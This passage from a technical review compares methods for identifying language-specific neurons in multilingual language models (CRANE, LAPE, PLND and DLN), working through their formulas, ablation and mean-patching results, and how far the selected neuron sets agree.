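CRANE begins with the model's final output. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that assigns a total amount of relevance to the output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until every neuron has a share. In the simplest case, an output y is a sum of inputs aᵢ with weights wᵢ. If y has relevance R, input i receives

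Rᵢ = R · aᵢwᵢ / y

Suppose two inputs contribute 1.5 and 0.5 to an output of 2, and the output has a relevance of 2. The inputs then receive relevance scores of 1.5 and 0.5. These scores always add up to the relevance of the output, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Transformers also contain softmax, normalisation and multiplication of activations, which need extra rules. Le and Li use an existing extension called AttnLRP. A closely related method from Arora and colleagues, RelP, shows how such rules can work. It treats the attention weights, the scale factor in normalisation and the curved part of SiLU as constants for the current text. Where two activations multiply each other, as in a gated block, it halves the gradient so that the same relevance does not count twice. The relevance of neuron j for an output score s is then its activation times the gradient:

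Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂s/∂aⱼ

A neuron with a large activation gets a relevance score of zero if the output does not depend on it (the gradient is zero), but PLND would give it a high score if its output weights were large.

Arora and colleagues found through interventions that RelP identifies neurons that matter to a model's output. They tested how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs in English sentences. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb when they preserved only about 200 neurons with high relevance and replaced all others with their averages. Replacing just those 200 neurons removed nearly all of the preference. However, this was one narrow task, and because relevance is computed on the intact model, it does not show how far other neurons would compensate for a missing one.

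### The kurtosis contrast

CRANE adds up each neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text, which gives one value per text. Repeating this for many texts produces a distribution of relevance for each neuron and language. CRANE then computes the kurtosis of the distribution:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for distributions with heavy tails, in which a few values lie very far from the mean. Le and Li reason that a neuron needed for a language will tend to have a more concentrated or heavy-tailed distribution in that language than in others.

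Four invented neurons show what this score rewards:

| Neuron | Relevance on French texts | Mean relevance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | About 5 on every text, with normally distributed variation | 5 | 3 |
| F | 1 on half of the texts, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 1 |
| G | 1 on one text in 100, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 98 |
| H | 0.001 on one text in 100, 0 on the rest | 0.00001 | 98 |

Neuron E contributes most to French, and on every text, but its kurtosis is low. Neurons G and H have the same very high kurtosis, although G contributes a thousand times as much as H. Kurtosis subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it does not depend on the average relevance or its scale. Ranking by kurtosis favours neurons that matter on a few texts and hardly at all on the others, which could include neurons for a rare word or topic. PLND's rule has almost the opposite effect, since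 it selects only neurons that contribute on every document.

CRANE normalises kurtosis within each layer before applying a threshold. To illustrate the contrast between languages, Le and Li plot each neuron's kurtosis in the target language against its highest kurtosis in any other language, with a threshold of 1 on both axes. Neurons above the threshold only for the target language are the best candidates. But the published algorithm selects neurons by their kurtosis in the target language alone. If the experiments followed it literally, a neuron with heavy tails in every language could be selected for every language.

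The choice of statistic matters less than it would in LAPE, because Le and Li use kurtosis only to find candidate neurons. They define specificity as functional necessity, so they use zero-ablation to test whether a set of neurons qualifies. They acknowledge that another statistic might work as well or better.

### CRANE against LAPE

Le and Li compared CRANE with LAPE, the method of Tang and colleagues, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using equal numbers of disabled neurons. They also disabled random neurons. To summarise the effects, they introduced a score called LangSpec-F1. If Δ is the fall in the target language's score, M the largest fall in any other language and S the target language's original score, then

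precision = Δ / (Δ + M),  recall = Δ / S

LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Improvements count as a drop of zero. The table gives percentage accuracy on one test per language: MMLU for English, C-Eval for Chinese and Belebele for Vietnamese.

| Neurons disabled | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
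| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
| Random, matched to English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
| Random, matched to Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |
| Random, matched to Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |

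Deactivating CRANE's sets does much more damage than deactivating LAPE's. The Vietnamese set is the best example. Deactivating it lowers the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points, but also lowers the English score by 10.6, so its precision is only 0.58. Le and Li describe such sets as "language-selective but non-exclusive".

The Chinese set does not fit even that description, since deactivating it lowered the Vietnamese score by 3.8 points and the Chinese score by only 1.6. Deactivating random neurons lowered the Chinese score by 3.1 points and gave a LangSpec-F1 about twice as high. These Chinese results contradict the paper's claim that CRANE consistently beats both baselines.

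A second test used open-ended questions, with GPT-4o rating the answers from 1 to 10. CRANE's LangSpec-F1 was 0.53 for English, 0.46 for Chinese and 0.13 for Vietnamese, while LAPE's was at most 0.11. Random neurons reached 0.44 for English. Deactivating the Vietnamese set, the best one on the multiple-choice tests, lowered the English rating by 1.1 points and the Vietnamese rating by only 0.2. However, the Vietnamese rating started at 1.9, so it could fall by at most 0.9 points.

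The researchers then disabled the same neurons in the chat version of the model, without running the detector again. The Vietnamese set became more selective. Disabling it lowered multiple-choice scores by 12 points in Vietnamese and 2.9 in English, a precision of 0.80. The English set became less selective. Disabling it lowered chat ratings by 3.8 points in Vietnamese and 2.0 in English. These tests had no random control.

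The two versions of the model and two kinds of test give twelve results for CRANE's sets. Performance fell most in the target language in six of them, compared with the four expected by chance. CRANE clearly finds neurons that affect the model's performance, but the evidence that they are specific to one language is mixed.

The comparison with LAPE is also less decisive than it looks from the scores. Disabling LAPE's Chinese neurons lowered only the Chinese score, so the set's precision is 1, but its LangSpec-F1 is close to zero because the score fell by just 0.6 points. LangSpec-F1 combines specificity with the size of the effect, and CRANE's advantage comes mainly from its larger effects. Disabling LAPE's English neurons even harmed English less than disabling random neurons did, so the methods may not have disabled comparable units. Le and Li count each column of the block's matrices as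 a neuron, so their sets may include units other than the hidden-layer neurons that LAPE selects.

The tests make the results harder to interpret in two ways. First, all three are multiple-choice tests with four options, so guessing gives 25%. A model that lost all its ability in Chinese would fall from 34.7% to 25%. That gives a recall of only 0.28 and limits LangSpec-F1 to 0.44, even with perfect precision. Second, MMLU and C-Eval mostly test subject knowledge, while Belebele tests reading comprehension, so neurons needed for reading a passage in any language could look specific to Vietnamese. Using Belebele for all three languages would have avoided this second problem, because it has the same passages and questions in English and Chinese.

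Le and Li did not compare CRANE with PLND. The later paper *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used LAPE and its revised version as the baselines.

### Scoring on aligned translations

With both PLND and CRANE, a difference in content can look like a difference in language. Suppose 20% of the French texts in a corpus are about football, but only 5% of the English ones. A neuron with an importance of 1 on football texts and 0 on all others would average 0.20 in French and 0.05 in English. It would seem four times as important for French, although it responds only to the topic.

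Sentence-aligned translations would remove this difference. A detector could score each neuron on the same sentence s in every language and compute

Dⱼ(s) = Impⱼ(s in French) − average of Impⱼ(s in the other languages)

The football neuron would have the same importance on each translation, so its D would be 0. Averaging D over many sentences would favour neurons that contribute more to French whatever the text is about. Comparing translations also removes the variation between easy and difficult sentences, so the detector would need fewer texts to find a given difference.

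Alignment does not control for token count. If a sentence has 12 tokens in English and 27 in Thai, a neuron with the same typical activation in both gets a PLND score 1.5 times as high in Thai, so the score would need to be adjusted for length. Translations can also differ in style from text originally written in the language, and a neuron that responds to a script would still look like a language neuron.

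Experiments with aligned text suggest that content has a large effect. When Wang and colleagues classified neurons on translated examples, almost no neuron stayed in the same category (active in all languages, some, one or none) across all the examples of a task, partly because a single exception was enough to rule it out. They also zeroed the neurons active in only one language. On XNLI, a test of logical relations between sentences, this changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in eight of nine languages and lowered it by 1.8 points in Chinese. Aligned text alone therefore does not guarantee that a detector finds necessary neurons. The classification used only the sign of the activation, so it did not test deactivation scoring.

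None of the detectors described so far scores neurons by deactivation on one text aligned across all its languages. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *LANDeRMT*, come close. They wanted to fine-tune models for translation without letting the languages interfere with one another, so they estimated how much the translation loss would change if a neuron's output hⱼ were zero:

|ΔL| ≈ |hⱼ · ∂L/∂hⱼ|

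Unlike PLND's score, this estimate depends on the final prediction. The method also computes the variance of each neuron's importance across languages. It treats the neurons with the highest variance as language-specific and assigns each to the language where it is most important. In the experiments, about 10% of the neurons in four selected layers were language-specific.

The data consisted of translations between English and German, Italian, French, Arabic or Chinese. Each pair had its own sentences, so differences in content between, for example, the French and German texts could still affect the scores. Variance also favours neurons that are important overall. A neuron with importances of 10, 11 and 12 in three languages has a variance of 0.67, while one with 0, 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.22, although only the second is specific to one language.

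Zhu and colleagues used fine-tuning to test their division of neurons into general and language-specific ones. For English to French, training both the general and the French-English neurons gave a BLEU score of 31.9, compared with 27.6 for training all neurons in the same layers and 28.2 for training only the general ones. For English to Chinese, training only the general neurons scored higher, at 23.5 against 22.5. These results show whether the division is useful for training, but not whether disabling a language's neurons would harm only that language.

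Arora and colleagues' experiment on opposites uses the same six words in all nine languages, an alignment that *LANDeRMT* lacks. It measures relevance, which only approximates the effect of deactivation. Because every word appears equally often in each language, a neuron that contributes only when the word is "hot" has an AUROC of 0.5 for every language and is not counted as a language neuron. In the same data, the researchers found hundreds of neurons that strongly encoded language and tens that encoded a word's meaning or the property it describes, such as temperature. One neuron in the last layer had an average attribution of 24% on Hindi prompts and 0% on the rest. But no single neuron controlled the output language, and because the experiment used only one short question format, it cannot show which neurons a language needs in general.

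## Overlap between activation distributions: DLN

LAPE and average precision reduce a neuron's behaviour in a language to simple values, such as how often its activation is above zero or its average activation on each text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* introduced distribution-aware language neuron selection (DLN) in September 2026. DLN instead compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations. It counts a neuron as specific to French, for example, if its activations on French tokens are distributed very differently from its activations on every other language. The French values can be higher or lower than the others, and they can be negative.

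### The algorithm

The DLN study used the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each language and record every neuron's gate activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, build one histogram per language. All seven histograms use the same 400 bins, which cover three standard deviations on either side of the neuron's overall mean.
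3. Compute the overlap coefficient for every pair of languages.
4. Split the languages into two groups so that the highest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as low as possible.
5. Keep the neuron if this highest overlap is at or below a threshold τ.
6. Assign the neuron to the smaller group.

If f_b and s_b are the shares of French and Spanish tokens in bin b, the overlap coefficient is

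overlap(French, Spanish) = Σ_b min(f_b, s_b)

The overlap coefficient is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they have no bin in common. It also determines how accurately someone could guess a token's language from the neuron's activation on that token. If the token is equally likely to be French or Spanish, the best possible accuracy is 1 − overlap/2, so an overlap of 0.40 allows 80% correct guesses. This is a demanding standard because it applies to single tokens. Average precision and sparse probes use activations averaged over a whole text, so a small difference per token can become a reliable difference per text.

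Seven languages can be split into two groups in 63 ways. Single-linkage clustering finds the best split without trying them all. It starts with each language in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two groups that contain the most similar pair of languages from different groups, until only two groups remain.

The study sets the threshold τ so that the lowest 1% of overlap coefficients in the model, not 1% of neurons, fall below it. For Llama-3.1-8B, τ is about 0.40, and 3,626 of the 458,752 neurons (0.8%) passed.

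Splitting the languages into exactly two groups rarely hides a more complicated structure. Only 50 of the 3,626 neurons had a third group distinct enough to pass the same threshold.

Step 6 assumes that a neuron is most closely associated with the languages that differ from the majority. If a neuron is active in English, French, Spanish and Indonesian but silent in the other three languages (Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese), DLN assigns it to those three. With an even number of languages, the two groups could be the same size, so the rule would need a way to break ties.

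The overlap coefficient is 0 whenever two distributions have no bin in common, however far apart they are. The DLN study tried replacing it with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which accounts for the size of the gap. The resulting set of single-language neurons had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.47 with the original set and less than half its selectivity ratio. Selecting for large distances favoured neurons whose activations vary a lot, even if their distributions overlap.

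### A worked example

This invented neuron has a positive activation on every token in three languages. The table shows the share of tokens in each of four bins:

| Language | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| English | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

The activation probability is 1 in all three languages, so the entropy is at its maximum of 1.10 nats and LAPE treats the neuron as general. The overlap coefficients are very different:

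- French and Spanish: 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30
- French and English: 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.25
- Spanish and English: 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.90

There are three possible splits. Separating French from the other two languages gives a highest overlap of 0.30. Separating either Spanish or English gives 0.90, because it puts Spanish and English in different groups. The best split is therefore the one that separates French. Because 0.30 is below 0.40, DLN keeps the neuron and assigns it to French.

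Average precision would find this neuron too, because its average activation is highest on French texts. But average precision could miss a neuron that has the same average activation in every language but a different distribution in one of them. For example, its activations might stay close to the average in Spanish and English but be either low or high in French. DLN would find such a neuron if the overlaps between the distributions were small enough.

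### Four activation patterns

The DLN study describes four patterns among the neurons that it assigns to one language. LAPE can find only one of them:

| Activations on the neuron's own language | Activations on the other languages | Result with LAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Low entropy, so LAPE can select it |
| Negative | Positive | Entropy close to the maximum |
| Positive | Positive, but at a different level | Entropy close to the maximum |
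| Negative | Negative, but at a different level | Fails the activity filter |

The negative patterns occur mainly in the English neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, 70% of the English neurons have a negative average activation on English text, compared with at most 4% of the neurons for any other language. The contrast is similar in SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B. The average French neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has an activation of 1.13 on French and −0.03 on other languages, the pattern LAPE was designed to find. The average English neuron has an activation of 0.05 on English and 0.69 on other languages. Many of the English neurons are therefore active in the other six languages and nearly inactive in English.

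The study's claim that English neurons with negative averages are "entirely undetectable to positive-rate metrics" is too strong. A neuron that is mostly negative on English and mostly positive elsewhere has a much lower activation probability on English, so a score other than entropy could find it from activation probabilities alone. The average-precision method of Kojima and colleagues can already find such neurons, but the DLN study did not include it in its comparison.

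Activation probabilities lose the differences between two negative distributions. With SiLU, these differences can't exceed about 0.28, but there is evidence that models use the negative range. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) examined a small group of neurons whose outputs are far from normally distributed. Zeroing only the negative inputs to these neurons' activation functions sharply reduced the models' performance on grammar tests, while doing the same to many more neurons outside the group had little effect. These experiments show that negative values can carry information a model needs, although they tested syntax rather than language identity.

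### Single-language and multi-language neurons

If the smaller group contains one language, the study calls the neuron a single-language neuron. If it contains two or three, the neuron is a multi-language neuron. Llama-3.1-8B has 2,972 single-language neurons and 654 multi-language neurons, but the proportions differ greatly between languages:

| Language | Single-language neurons | Multi-language neurons | Multi-language share |
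|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 27 | 376 | 93.3% |
| Japanese | 247 | 371 | 60.0% |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 148 | 42.7% |
| English | 188 | 76 | 28.8% |
| Spanish | 616 | 220 | 26.3% |
| French | 780 | 198 | 20.2% |
| Indonesian | 915 | 84 | 8.4% |

Chinese has hardly any neurons of its own, and it shares 232 of its 403 neurons only with Japanese. Mean-patching these 232 neurons, which replaces their activations with their averages on the other five languages, raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by 1.24 nats and the loss on Japanese by 0.92. Chinese also has the highest share of multi-language neurons in SmolLM3-3B (88.1%) and Qwen3-4B (83.4%).

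Zhang and colleagues' revised entropy score assigned 407 neurons to Chinese and Japanese. Averaged over the four largest language groups, DLN's multi-language neurons did 6.85 times as much damage per neuron to their group's languages as the neurons selected by the revised score.

The study attributes the Chinese-Japanese group to shared characters, as Tang and colleagues did for the overlap between their LAPE sets. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* found a similar overlap using LAPE on another model, SeaLLMs3 7B. But the other five languages in the DLN study all use the Latin alphabet, so a neuron that responds to any non-Latin script, or one that responds only to Latin letters, would also end up in the Chinese-Japanese group. Including Korean or Russian would help distinguish these cases. Shared characters also can't explain the 78 neurons assigned to Chinese,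 Japanese and Vietnamese together.

The overlap does not appear in every model or with every detector. In the small multilingual model XGLM-564M, Kojima and colleagues found that the Chinese and Japanese sets shared only 27 of 2,000 neurons, fewer than the Chinese and French sets did. Part of the difference may come from average precision, which gives lower scores to neurons that respond strongly to two languages.

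Other groups vary between models. Disabling the 26 neurons shared by Indonesian and Vietnamese in Llama-3.1-8B had little effect, but disabling the corresponding group in SmolLM3-3B did considerable damage. The DLN study suggests that SmolLM3-3B depends on a few shared neurons for these languages because it officially supports neither. English most often shares neurons with French and Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, but with Chinese in Qwen3-4B, which the study links to that model's focus on Chinese.

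### Damage under mean-patching

The main experiment compared single-language neurons from DLN with the sets that LAPE and the revised entropy score selected. DLN selected 2,972 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE 4,587 and the revised score 1,814. The researchers mean-patched each language's set and measured the rise in loss on Wikipedia text that they had not used for detection. The table shows on-target damage for LAPE and DLN:

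| Language | LAPE neurons | DLN neurons | LAPE damage (nats) | DLN damage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.332 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.918 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.336 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 2.169 | 1.596 |

DLN's sets did more damage in five of the seven languages, with fewer neurons in four of them. To compare sets of different sizes, the study divides the damage in each language by the number of neurons in the set and averages the results. By this measure, DLN's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage as LAPE's and 3.1 times as much as those from the revised score. On FLORES, a collection of translated sentences, the figures were 5.4 and 3.2.

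The size of the advantage over LAPE depends on how it is calculated. Without English, the Wikipedia figure falls from 4.9 to 3.6. Dividing the total damage in all seven languages by the total number of neurons gives 3.3.

DLN's sets also did little damage to other languages, averaging 0.006 nats. The study reports a selectivity ratio of 274 for these sets, about twice that of the revised score and 12 times that of LAPE. Elsewhere it reports a ratio of 198 for the same sets, which matches their average on-target damage of 1.20 nats. The two figures probably come from different ways of averaging, and both are well above the ratios for the entropy scores.

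The results for other models vary more. These are the average on-target damages on Wikipedia text:

| Model | LAPE neurons | DLN neurons | LAPE damage (nats) | DLN damage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,587 | 2,972 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3,962 | 2,254 | 0.59 | 1.40 |
| Aya-23-8B | 4,587 | 3,800 | 0.28 | 1.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,502 | 3,058 | 1.61 | 1.85 |

DLN has a large advantage in three of these models but only a small one in Qwen3-4B. There, LAPE's sets did more damage than DLN's in Chinese, French, Indonesian and Japanese, and DLN's average damage per neuron was only 1.3 times LAPE's, so the study's headline figure of 4.9 is not typical of all models.

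On English text, mean-patching raised the activation of a typical neuron in the English set from about 0.05 to 0.69, so the damage came largely from switching on neurons that are normally almost inactive in English. Zero-ablation, which leaves most of these neurons close to their usual English values, raised the loss by only 0.011 nats. The neurons' activations clearly differ between English and other languages, but this experiment does not show that the model needs these neurons to process English.

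The choice of neurons still matters, because moving randomly chosen neurons by comparable amounts did only about 1% as much damage on average.

### The missing Chinese set

DLN's 27 Chinese-only neurons had almost no effect, mainly because DLN puts most of the neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese in a separate Chinese-Japanese group.

This makes the sets easier to interpret, but it leaves no effective way to disable Chinese alone. In Aya-23-8B, mean-patching the single-language Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 0.25 nats. Patching the multi-language neurons as well raised it by 2.36 nats, but also did more damage to other languages, much of it to Japanese.

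The assignment also affects the selectivity ratio. Damage to Japanese counts as off-target if the neuron is in the Chinese set, but on-target if it is in the Chinese-Japanese group. Some of the improvement in selectivity can therefore come from reclassifying shared neurons, even if their effect on the model is unchanged.

### Steering with the English neurons

The researchers also tested whether DLN's English neurons can control the language of generated text. They divided the neurons by the sign of their average activation on English. To switch from English to French, for example, they replaced the English neurons' activations with averages from other languages and set the French neurons to their French averages. They reversed the procedure to switch to English.

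Each language had 400 test samples, half from Wikipedia and half from FLORES. An automatic language identifier then measured how often Llama-3.1-8B produced text in the intended language. The table shows averages over the other six languages:

| English neurons patched | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE (61 neurons) | 1% | 97% |
| DLN, positive average on English (68 neurons) | 15% | 96% |
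| DLN, negative average on English (all) | 75% | 71% |
| DLN, negative average on English (top 68) | 76% | 43% |

Only the neurons with negative averages reliably switched the output away from English. The top 68 worked as well as the full group, so the advantage does not come from using more neurons. The neurons with positive averages had some success with Chinese (39%) and Japanese (49%) but none with the other four languages.

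The study concludes that the negative neurons form "a functionally distinct circuit" for switching from English to another language. A simpler explanation is that many of them may signal that the text is not in English, since they are active in all six other languages and quiet in English. Raising their activations would then make the model less likely to use English, while the neurons for the target language determine which language it uses instead. DLN labels the neurons that are quiet in English as English neurons only because English is the smaller group.

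The results for switching to English are less informative. Models trained mostly on English often produce it by default, so LAPE's 97% success rate does not show that its neurons are particularly effective. The smaller negative group also did much worse than the full one at switching to English, so the number of neurons affects these results.

Another version of the experiment confirms the importance of the shared Chinese neurons. Single-language neurons alone never switched Llama-3.1-8B from English to Chinese, but adding the multi-language neurons raised the success rate to 89%. The average success rate for switching to Chinese from the six other languages was 14% with single-language neurons, 65% with LAPE and 76% with both kinds of DLN neuron. LAPE did better than the combined DLN set when the original language was French, Vietnamese or Indonesian.

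These tests measured only the language of the output. They did not check whether the text made sense or kept the original meaning.

### Languages and architectures tested

The DLN study covers only seven languages, and only models with gated feed-forward blocks and the SiLU activation function. According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), Google's Gemma models use a gated block with GELU, which, like SiLU, allows small negative values. DLN should be easy to apply to Gemma, but the DLN study did not test this.

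Ungated models could give different results. Some older ones use ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. Two of the four activation patterns require negative activations on the neuron's own language, so they could not occur in such a model. DLN could still separate languages by how often or how strongly a neuron is active, but it would lose the negative activations that explain much of its advantage for English.

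## How far the neuron sets agree

Different detectors often select neurons with very different effects on a model. This suggests that the sets contain different neurons, but only comparing the sets directly can show how much they differ. Such comparisons are rare, partly because the definition of a neuron varies between detectors.

### Different units, different totals

For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons and Kojima and colleagues count 1,359,872. The model has 32 layers. Its token vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and the hidden layer of each feed-forward block has 11,008. The first count covers only the hidden layers: 32 × 11,008 = 352,256. The second matches the number of outputs from all seven matrices in every layer. The four attention matrices and W_down have 4,096 outputs each, and W_gate and W_up have 11,008 each:

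32 × (5 × 4,096 + 2 × 11,008) = 1,359,872

The same formula reproduces Kojima and colleagues' total for the 13-billion-parameter model. The totals below for CRANE and PLND are based on the units that each method scores, with each matrix column counted as one output.

| Detector | Units counted | Total in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE | Hidden-layer coordinates | 352,256 |
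| CRANE | Columns of the three feed-forward matrices | 835,584 |
| PLND | Columns of the query, key and value matrices and W_up, and rows of W_down | 1,097,728 |
| Average precision | Outputs of all seven matrices | 1,359,872 |

These differences make percentages misleading. One percent of the network is about 3,500 units for LAPE and 13,600 for average precision. PLND can also count the same hidden-layer neuron twice.

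Comparing published sets directly would make the detectors seem to disagree more than they do. If the 2,000 French units chosen by average precision were spread evenly over all the units that method counts, about 518 would be outputs of W_gate, the only ones that correspond directly to LAPE's signal. LAPE's sets for this model average about 718 neurons. Even if LAPE's French set contained all 518, the Jaccard overlap would be only 518 / (2,000 + 718 − 518), or 0.24. The two studies also used different languages and texts, so a low overlap could have several causes.

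### LAPE and DLN on the same model

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* avoids these problems by applying LAPE and DLN to the same units, languages and source of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and DLN selected 2,972 single-language neurons. The two sets share 989:

J = 989 / (4,587 + 2,972 − 989) = 0.15

The shared neurons make up 22% of LAPE's set and 33% of DLN's. The model has 458,752 neurons, so two random sets of these sizes would share about

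4,587 × 2,972 / 458,752 = 30

The actual overlap is 33 times what would be expected by chance. The result for SmolLM3-3B is almost the same. LAPE selected 3,962 neurons and DLN selected 2,254, and the two sets have 749 in common. This is a Jaccard overlap of 0.14, again 33 times what would be expected by chance.

Part of this agreement arises because the detectors tend to select neurons from the same layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last six of the 32 layers contain 58% of LAPE's neurons and 73% of DLN's. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real ones would share about 79 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 in SmolLM3-3B. The actual overlaps are 13 and 14 times this stricter chance level.

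Differences in set size also limit the Jaccard overlap, which cannot exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's. For the full LAPE and DLN sets in Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is 0.65. For Chinese, LAPE has 715 neurons and DLN has 27, so the limit is about 0.04. For Spanish, with 619 and 616 neurons, it is almost 1.

The comparison leaves out DLN's 654 multi-language neurons, although LAPE has no separate category for such neurons and probably selects some of them. Including them would give a Jaccard overlap between 0.14 and 0.25, depending on how many LAPE also selected. The overlap would rise if LAPE had selected at least 86 of them. The published counts do not show whether it did, but it seems likely because LAPE's Chinese set is large and disabling that set also harms Japanese.

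Negative activations explain little of the disagreement. Only about 160 of DLN's single-language neurons have a negative average activation on their own language, and most of those are English neurons. Even if LAPE missed all of them, they would make up 8% of the 1,983 neurons that only DLN selected.

A more general reason is that the two scores select for different patterns of positive activation. The table shows two hypothetical neurons in a model tested on seven languages. The example assumes that languages differ only in how often a neuron's activation is positive. The positive values have the same distribution in every language, and so do the negative values.

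| Neuron | Active on French tokens | Active on tokens in each other language | Entropy (maximum 1.95) | Overlap coefficient | Likely to be selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 56% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.45 | LAPE |
| Y | 95% | 30% | 1.82 | 0.35 | DLN |

Neuron X is active almost only on French, but it is inactive on 44% of French tokens, so its activation can't distinguish those tokens from text in other languages. Neuron Y separates French from the other languages better on single tokens, but its entropy is high because it is also active in those languages. The real neuron sets differ in the same direction. On French text, LAPE's French neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have an average activation of 0.65, compared with 1.13 for DLN's.

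### What the shared neurons do

The DLN study also separately tested the neurons that only one detector selected and those that both selected. The table shows the average damage on Wikipedia text under mean-patching.

| Model | Selected by | Neurons | On-target damage (nats) | Off-target damage (nats) | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 | 203 |
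| Llama-3.1-8B | DLN only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 | 5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Both | 749 | 0.331 | 0.001 | 239 |
| SmolLM3-3B | DLN only | 1,505 | 0.707 | 0.003 | 204 |
| SmolLM3-3B | LAPE only | 3,213 | 0.150 | 0.049 | 3 |

The shared neurons are the most selective in both models. Per neuron, they did about nine times as much on-target damage as the neurons that only LAPE selected. Agreement between the detectors therefore seems a useful sign that a neuron matters to one language. But requiring agreement is also a stricter criterion, and DLN's selectivity rises when its own cut-off is stricter. A fairer test would compare the 989 shared neurons with DLN's 989 highest-ranked ones.

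The neurons that only DLN selected cause at least as much total damage as the shared ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, much of the damage from the DLN-only neurons may come from English. DLN's full English set raised the loss on English by 1.47 nats, and LAPE's English set is too small to include more than a third of those neurons.

Patching the two groups of neurons separately does less total damage than patching the whole set at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the shared neurons and the DLN-only neurons separately did 0.56 nats of damage in total, while patching DLN's full set did 1.20. In SmolLM3-3B, the figures were 1.04 and 1.40. When only one group is patched, the other probably makes up for some of the loss, so the damage from patching the shared neurons alone understates how much the model relies on them.

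### Agreement between similar scores

Agreement is much higher when only the formula for comparing distributions changes. The DLN study replaced the overlap coefficient with three other measures that also have a fixed maximum. The Jaccard overlap with the original neuron set was 0.99 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, 0.95 for Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.92 for squared Hellinger distance. Changing the clustering method gave overlaps of 0.96 to 0.99.

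The Wasserstein-1 and energy distances, which grow with the size of the gap between distributions, agreed less well with the original. Their Jaccard overlaps were 0.47 and 0.58. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from the additional neurons they selected. Their sets were much larger, at 5,603 and 4,797 neurons, so the overlaps could not have exceeded 0.53 and 0.62. The overlaps and set sizes imply that the Wasserstein-1 set contains about 92% of DLN's original neurons and the energy-distance set about 96%.

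The distances also rank neurons differently. When the researchers kept only the top 2,972 neurons by Wasserstein-1 distance, on-target damage was 0.62 nats, about half the damage from DLN's original set. LAPE differs from DLN even more, because their overlap is 0.15, far below the limit of 0.65.

The high agreement between DLN's variants shows that the choice of bounded measure hardly affects the result. It does not show that DLN finds the right neurons, because the variants use the same activations and assign neurons to languages in the same way, and would share any errors that these choices cause.

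### English: the fewest neurons or the most

Detectors can also lead to different conclusions about the same language. With LAPE, Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 model, far fewer than for any other language they tested. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* compared 18 languages and also found that English had the fewest LAPE neurons in Qwen2.5, Gemma2 and SeaLLMs models. But Zhao and colleagues conclude from PLND that English has "a predominant number of language-specific neurons" in Vicuna and Mistral.

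Zhao and colleagues base this conclusion on the limited overlap between English and other languages, not on neuron counts. Overlap percentages give the relative sizes of two sets if the overlap is known as a percentage of each set. If 40% of French neurons are also English neurons, but only 10% of English neurons are also French neurons, the English set is four times as large. A low percentage in one direction is not enough, because it could also mean that English shares few neurons with other languages.

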